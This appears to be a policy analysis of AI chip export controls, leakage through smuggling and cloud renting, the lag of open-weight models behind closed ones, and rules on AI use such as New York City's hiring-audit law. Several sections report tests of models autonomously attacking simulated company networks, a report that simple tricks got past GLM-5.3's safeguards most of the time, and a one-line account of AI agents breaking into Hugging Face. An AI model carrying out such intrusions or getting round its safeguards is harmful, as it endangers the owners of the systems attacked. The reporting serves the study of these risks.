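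Nvidia plans to hire a chief compliance officer and to make customers run software that tracks where its chips are. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), the Chip Security Act pending in Congress would require companies to do more to track chips, and McGuire also wants large exports to untrusted buyers anywhere in the world to require a licence.

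### Renting chips abroad

Tracking software can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. Chinese companies have openly rented advanced chips abroad, because American law generally allowed it until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s.

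King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents of US computing power. The upper figure is the most that anyone could rent. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million, removing chips that serve the leading American developers left 11 million, and sorting through the remaining small buyers left 9 million. The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true total is probably close to the lower figure, and cites another simulation that gave about 1 million. Cloud companies may know the real total, but they haven't published it.

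These numbers can be roughly checked against other estimates of China's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled and 670,000 to 1 million rented gives 2.5 to 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip China had obtained by any means. In a companion article with the same title, Corvino estimated the total from how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and got about 2.8 million, nearly the same as the count. Corvino warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

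The November rule on remote access now requires a licence for rentals above a threshold of 12 million units of the regulators' measure of chip power. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal is more than 40 times that size. By the figures in the previous section, 760 H100s would need over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

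Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. The Carnegie Endowment found Chinese customers with reservations of five to seven years, so many contracts will outlast that deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application separately, and nobody knows yet how many it will grant. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. The bureau also threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

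The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as the "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy chips. But renting undermines a government's controls less than smuggling does, because the owner of a data centre in Johor can quickly cut off a tenant, while the US can't cut off access to a chip that has been smuggled into China for as long as the chip works.

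### Chinese chips

China's own factories are still a small source of compute. About 220,000 of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents above were legally imported H20s, so domestic chips account for at most 1 million, less than 5% of the world's stock. The actual figure is lower, because some of the remainder must be other Nvidia chips that China bought legally.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, is probably the main limit on China's AI chip output. Chinese factories can make more processors than they can equip with this memory, though output may rise substantially in 2027 and 2028 as domestic memory production grows. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that leading Chinese developers increasingly doubt that domestic chips will catch up soon.

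Congress is also trying to slow China's own chip production. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act by the end of 2026. The Act would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which are used to print chips. Like Harstad's plan to buy foreign coal deposits, the ban relies on the idea that a limit works better if rival producers can't expand to replace the lost supply. But Harstad's plan has a coalition pay the deposits' owners, while nobody is offering to pay China to make fewer chips.

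### The H200 decision

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Officials had previously refused licences by default for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. They now judge each application on its merits (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100 but has more memory.

The seller must show that exports won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. By default, officials still refuse Chinese companies that want the chips outside China. A Chinese firm may therefore find it easier to get H200s in Beijing, where Americans can't switch them off, than in Kuala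 Lumpur.

King reports that licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer. Nine customers buying their full allowance would get 675,000 chips in total, slightly more than the median estimate of the number smuggled through 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that licensed sales give China powerful chips it wouldn't otherwise have, and that the conditions are hard to enforce.

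Nvidia has long argued that tight controls push China to develop its own chips. If so, selling H200s could keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and reduce the money available to Chinese chipmakers. But American sales can do little to hold back those chipmakers if China's government restricts imports, as it did with the H20 after the United States allowed sales again in July 2025.

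### Buying before a rule takes effect

Companies that expect a chip ban buy sooner, just as oil owners in Sinn's green paradox sell sooner when they expect a tax. China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025. Some customers may have ordered early because they expected the restriction, but they would have wanted H20s anyway, so we can't tell from the total how much of the buying was a response to the threat.

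Hoarding finished chips is expensive because they lose value as better ones appear. Memory may be better to stockpile. A manufacturer short of high-bandwidth memory can save what it buys today for processors it makes after a ban, and outsiders can't easily count such stocks.

A government can reduce early buying by giving little warning of new limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security put its November rule on public display on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th, although predictions of tougher rules were already circulating. The H200 decision may instead encourage early buying, because a customer who thinks the next Congress might withdraw permission has a reason to buy its full allowance now.

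### A rival's access and the world's total

How much of the policy's effect is lost depends on what it is meant to reduce. Suppose a ban stops Nvidia from selling China a million chips, and other customers buy them all. Smugglers then bring 250,000 of those chips into China, and Chinese companies rent another 250,000 abroad. Chinese factories respond to the ban by making the equivalent of 100,000 more.

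| Change, in thousands of chips | Used by Chinese companies | Used by everyone else | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to China | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Nvidia sells to other customers | 0 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Smuggling | +250 | −250 | 0 |
| Renting abroad | +250 | −250 | 0 |
| Extra Chinese production | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Net effect | −400 | +500 | +100 |

Chinese companies end up with 400,000 fewer chips, so leakage is 60% when measured by their access. The world as a whole ends up with 100,000 more, so leakage is 110% when measured by total compute. A government competing with China might be satisfied with this result, but one worried about how many dangerous models the world can train and run would have made that problem slightly worse.

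If Nvidia sells everything it can make, smuggling and renting only move compute from one user to another. Buying chips before a ban takes effect also changes when the buyer gets the compute. If Nvidia has spare capacity, a ban reduces production, but Nvidia may make another chip for each one smuggled or rented. The conditions on H200 sales are meant to stop Chinese orders from displacing American ones, which suggests that officials think capacity is scarce.

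Extra Chinese production, by contrast, adds to the world's total. If it grew from 100,000 to 500,000 in the example, Chinese companies would have as much compute as before the ban, and the world would have half a million more chips. Leakage includes only the growth that the controls cause, since some would have happened without them. The controls' effect on Chinese production matters more each year. They mostly affect who uses American chips while China makes few of its own, but once it makes many, they may add a second supply that the US cannot regulate.

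Actual leakage can't be calculated without knowing how many chips China would have bought had there been no limits. If it would have had 3 million H100-equivalents by now, compared with the 1.2 million it obtained legally or made, then 1.33 million smuggled and rented chips would have undone 74% of the reduction. If it would have had 5 million, they would have undone 35%.

### Evidence that the controls still work

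Even if the high estimate of smuggling is right, China has only about an eighth of the world's stock of AI compute, or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which 1.6 million were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of global AI compute at 5% at the end of 2025. King judges that the controls on sales "appear to be working", because China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026.

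Prices also suggest that smuggling is difficult. If it were easy, competition between dealers would push the price of a smuggled chip down towards the ordinary price. A markup of 50–100% affects buyers like a heavy tax, with the money going to dealers instead of a government.

Chinese developers also report shortages. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to several leading Chinese AI companies in 2026, concludes that a lack of compute is holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese industry. The controls probably caused much of that shortage, though China's own restrictions on H20 imports contributed.

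Renting computing power is the weakest part of this case. By King's low estimate, it raises the compute available to Chinese companies by over 60%, and the rule against it is only weeks old. Developers short of chips can also still get capable models, either by learning from a rival's model through distillation or by downloading an open-weight one.

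## How long does a limit on production keep a capability out of reach?

AI also differs from fuel because people can copy a trained model, while every barrel of oil has to be pumped. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

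When one country limits oil production, foreign producers replace only part of the cut, because each new well tends to cost more than the last. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so once a foreign developer has published a comparable one, that developer can supply everyone, even if all the others hold back. Leakage, the share of the cut that foreign supply replaces, then approaches 100%. A production control therefore only delays access to a capability, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and who has to wait.

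Running a copy of Kimi K3 at that size still takes at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the amount on a standard H100. A chip shortage therefore limits how many copies people can run at once, but it does little to stop a single user, who can rent the chips. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

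### How a capability spreads

When a developer withholds a model, others look for a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways to get one, including independent development, theft, distillation, buying access through an intermediary, and waiting for a competitor to release something similar.

Independent development can be very fast. Within weeks of Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at breaking into computers. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, did so in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. Ten runs are too few to tell those rates apart. OpenAI must already have been working on its own model, so Anthropic's restraint couldn't have delayed it.

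Better training methods let a developer with fewer chips catch up, but slowly. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a developer with an eighth of the leader's compute needs three doublings, or four years, to train what the leader can train today. China's best developers trail by months, so efficiency can't be the whole explanation. They also add chips, and they can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cautions against confusing the cost of using a model with the cost of producing one. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but savings on training have been smaller.

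Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model, avoids some of the cost of research and doesn't require the rival's weights. But a developer can copy only the skills that appear in those outputs. If a host makes its model refuse to write software that breaks into computers, developers can copy little of that skill. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so badly at this kind of work.

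That is a guess, and Kimi K3's other results give it mixed support. The Decoder also reports that the model came first in a ranking of front-end web coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of an expert mathematics test, where some American models score close to 90%. Hosts have no reason to refuse mathematics questions, so refusals can't explain that gap. Moonshot may have put more effort into web coding.

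Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model immediately, without having to train it. A government or gang that does this has good reason to keep the theft secret, so public comparisons of models won't include the stolen copy.

A single developer can decide to release a model's weights, which makes them available to everyone on the same day. American developers remain free to do this. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, welcomed the decision.

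Because there are several routes, closing one may achieve little. Commey treats each route as having a constant chance of success per year, so the rates add up. Suppose there are four independent routes, each of which would take two years on average by itself. Each has a rate of 0.5 a year, so the combined rate is 2 and the average wait for a substitute is six months. If a government closes one route completely, the combined rate falls to 1.5 and the wait rises to eight months. Closing three would raise it to two years.

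### The gap between open and closed models

Analysts measure how far a new open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis for this. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

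Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That month, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for computer attacks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, but warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests. In December, AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the open-weight model did about as well as a closed one from June on three new simulated networks, which implies a lag of about five months.

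| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Computer attacks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
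| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, December 2026 | Computer attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

All of these estimates count from the date a closed model became available or was announced. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true lead is probably longer.

Whether the gap is closing depends on the test. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't trust the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, the gap was 93 days on Raschka's closely related index. On computer attacks, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025,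 which narrowed to four to seven months by July 2026 and has broadly held since.

Even if the gap between closed and open-weight models stays steady, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous. Judging by the record so far, when closed models gain a worrying new ability, open-weight models will probably have it within a year.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. Between those dates, the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skills on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged probably the best open-weight model for such work when it was released. But Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run code of its choice on the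 target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on AISI's simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts. The two most capable closed models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

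One success in ten is enough to worry about when each attempt costs little and an attacker can keep trying. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it a way into the network. Their simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberate path to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap between Kimi K3 and what an ordinary customer could get from a closed model was narrower than these figures suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

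Later open-weight models have gone further. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found in October that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. By AISI's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up with Claude Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest of the new networks.

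### Who has to wait

A five-month delay helps if it falls on attackers, but Commey asks what happens when it falls mainly on defenders. A spy agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman, but the volunteers who maintain widely used software usually can't.

In Commey's model, a developer already has a dangerous but useful AI model and keeps it under control. Sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. The baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70, which give waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. To add up the time each group spends with a substitute, Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ, which is 0.35 in the baseline:

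Access of group i = λ_i / (ρ × (λ_i + ρ))

This always rises with λ_i, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. The table shows the baseline calculation.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Access under restriction, in discounted years | 2.09 | 1.90 |
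| Chance of having a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| What immediate release would add to that chance | 39 points | 50 points |

Nobody has measured these rates, and Commey labels them illustrative assumptions. If λ_S were 0.2 and λ_D were 1.5, release would add 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance and 22 to the defenders'.

A developer may still be right to withhold a model when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders. Under restriction, adversaries wait more than a year on average, and release would end that wait at once. They may also get more out of the model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries substitute four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them, and release adds more to their capability than to the defenders'. Release also helps opportunists, such as petty criminals who would never go to the trouble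 of stealing or distilling a model. Their substitution rate is close to zero, so release raises their chance of having the model from almost nothing to 100%. And the developer can't recall the weights if release turns out badly.

Commey then compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms. Under the baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately does almost as well, permanent control does worse, and publishing with minimal restrictions does worst. Commey warns against taking the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the model allowed at most two years. The ranking changes with the assumptions. Permanent control was best in 18% of 2,048 combinations of inputs. That share fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the input ranges and rose to 32% when they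 were widened.

The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. A rival's open-weight release breaks that assumption, because both groups can download it on the same day. If the baseline rates describe only the other routes, and a comparable open-weight model always appears after five months, the average waits fall to about 4.1 months for adversaries and 4.3 for defenders, a difference of less than a week. With gaps as short as those measured in 2026, restricting one model gives sophisticated adversaries little advantage in access, but it also doesn't delay them for long. The speed at which each side can put a model to use once it has one matters more than the difference in access.

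### Using the delay to build defences

Anthropic used its head start with Mythos Preview to let trusted organisations look for flaws in important software before attackers could. These organisations found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic's researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has reason to stress the model's dangers. But the index that Mantell and Stewart report also puts the two models close together, with GLM-5.3 at 160 and Mythos Preview at 165.

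Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Commey has a formula for the chance that defenders deploy their protection before adversaries get a substitute and before a public release at time τ. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, it is:

Chance of success = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

At the baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take just under five months on average to deploy. A head start of five months then works 55% of the time, a head start of a year 70%, and an unlimited one only 72%, because adversaries eventually find another route. If defenders took two years on average, five months would be enough only 16% of the time. Speeding up repairs can therefore help more than prolonging the restriction. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that repairs are already the bottleneck because frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

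### Does withholding disarm defenders?

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need good models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 in its defense. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster, and a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both claims can be true, because a model can help a skilled security team such as Hugging Face's and still leave a hospital worse off.

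Defenders who rely on closed models can also lose them suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A foreign government can't switch off a copy of an open-weight model that runs on a country's own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries without a frontier developer keep such models as a partial hedge.

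Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may even undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips AI needs. In much of the world, the practical choice is between a small model on a local server and a foreign company's service. If governments restrict open weights and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where regulators see less of how people use AI.

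The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people get around restrictions, but not that restricting open-weight models has increased harm, and the employees mostly wanted convenience rather than help with an attack. The argument also applies mainly to restrictions that leave people without an alternative. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more of this activity visible to auditors.

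Gomes would rather let weights circulate and build checks into the chips that run them, which could confirm what a chip was running or limit unverified work. This would move enforcement back to hardware, which people can't copy. But it would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use lack these checks and can run models people have already downloaded.

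## How well do rules on use work, and how are they evaded?

Once people can download a capable model, a government can no longer decide who has it, but it can still punish people for some of what they do with it. American state lawmakers already concentrate on use. Most of their AI bills don't regulate how companies build AI systems, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*.

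### Why the same output can be harmless or harmful

Supporters of use rules argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a scammer emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might only tell an employee that a deadline is close and a document needs attention. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To reliably prevent such emails, a developer would have to stop its model from writing any emails, including those for legitimate uses such as marketing.

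Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so the only way to guarantee that a model never helps one is to make it refuse all questions about bioengineering. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later. They therefore want the main defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, to be placed where attackers use the output.

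Safety engineers have long assessed systems for particular uses. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that a self-driving car is assessed for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas people who work on the safety of frontier models usually test them apart from any application. Stoica (2026) objects in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that tests before release can't foresee every task, tool and setting. The title of a February 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum states the conclusion: *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*.

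Use rules also have two advantages discussed earlier. Existing law already covers many of the harms, as Perault argues, and even a badly enforced use rule can be better for society than a charge on all AI, because it doesn't burden harmless users.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. Their essay first put nonconsensual sexual images of adults in the same group, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the public loses much less than it would if models refused to write emails. So even when a model lacks context, refusing can be sensible if few people have a good reason to ask. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) makes a similar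 argument in reply to them, that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 judgment that open models added little risk in finding software flaws is also out of date, because models such as Mythos Preview can now find them by the thousand. The essay's point about context still holds, since someone maintaining a program and someone trying to break into it ask a model for the same thing, but it now matters more who gets the answer first.

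### Paperwork and surveillance

A rule on use may apply to every office with an AI subscription, while a rule on models applies to only a handful of developers. In May 2024 Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued that regulating AI by use sounds friendlier to business but often reaches much further than regulating the technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed, writing that regulators of use "need to check on everyone's 'use' of everything" (quoted in Ball 2024, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*). He expected this to create a great deal of paperwork and end in universal surveillance, whereas a laboratory could comply with a rule on technology by itself, without restrictions on its customers.

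Ball replied that Mowshowitz had conflated two kinds of rule. One kind governs the use of AI in particular settings, such as classrooms, police departments and insurance companies. The other, which Ball prefers, prohibits conduct such as theft or fraud, whatever technology is used.

Ball's example came from a demonstration OpenAI had given that day, in which a researcher pointed a phone camera at his own face and GPT-4o guessed his mood. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball wondered whether ChatGPT had just become unlawful in European classrooms, and saw no reason why it should be, since a teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from the pupil's face. Ball passes over one reason for the ban, which is that cameras let an employer monitor a thousand workers all day, far more than a supervisor could watch.

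The surveillance objection mostly doesn't apply to laws on conduct, because police usually investigate a fraud after the victim complains and don't need to read everyone's messages beforehand. The EU's rules on high-risk uses are open to Mowshowitz's objection, and Ball dislikes them too. Hammond agreed in a reply to Ball's post that laws on conduct would be better than laws on use, but said they would still have a broader scope than oversight of a few laboratories selected by a compute threshold.

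A law on conduct works poorly when victims don't know that anyone has wronged them. If CV-sorting software ranks an applicant last because of her sex, she receives the same rejection as other rejected applicants. New York City tried to solve this by making employers disclose what their software does.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the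 women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, by a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

Few employers published an audit or a notice. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a motivated job seeker might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

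These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt from it or doesn't use such a tool.

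The published audits probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the sample were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have had a financial reason, since the highest fine, $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year for one violation, and a discrimination suit based on published figures could cost much more.

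Gerchick and colleagues kept searching until November 2024 and found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose an audit shows that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, it selected 45 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75.

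In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer protection department found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. All 32 companies had published an audit, so an employer that published nothing was less likely to attract attention than one that tried to comply.

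The software vendor's blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city otherwise waited for complaints and received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three to the right department and told one caller to complain to the employer. The city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The city cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would have had trouble finding such evidence with so few employers publishing audits.

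Local Law 144 is good evidence against relying on disclosure and complaints when the people affected can't see what happened to them. It is less informative about use rules that set a standard and pay inspectors to check compliance. Nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there is no reliable record of which employers use the automated employment decision tools it covers. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how the tools affect employees. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* reports that state legislators have also proposed letting rejected applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

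### Delays in Europe and Colorado

Broader use rules have produced little evidence of how well they work because lawmakers keep postponing them. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It also gave makers of regulated products with AI safety components, such as surgical robots, an extra year.

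One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so businesses wanted to see the standards first. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one, on quality management, while the rest were still under development. Raposo (2026), who considers the duties excessive, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

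Fitting rules to each setting takes work, since a standard that suits a bank may not suit a hospital. But the lack of standards only partly explains the delay to rules on use. The EU has no such standards for general-purpose models either, and the Commission hasn't requested any. It relies on a code of practice for developers instead, and it began enforcing their duties on schedule. Officials can ask a few large developers to sign a code, but this is much harder with thousands of businesses that have little in common beyond their use of AI.

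Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in 2024. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is narrower than the old one, which the state never implemented, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*.

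Colorado's amended AI law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. Yeh (2026) explains in Taiwan's Sun Media that a deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such software. The deployer must also give anyone who receives an unfavourable decision a plain explanation within 30 days, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that a bank will have to show a rejected borrower all the data the AI used.

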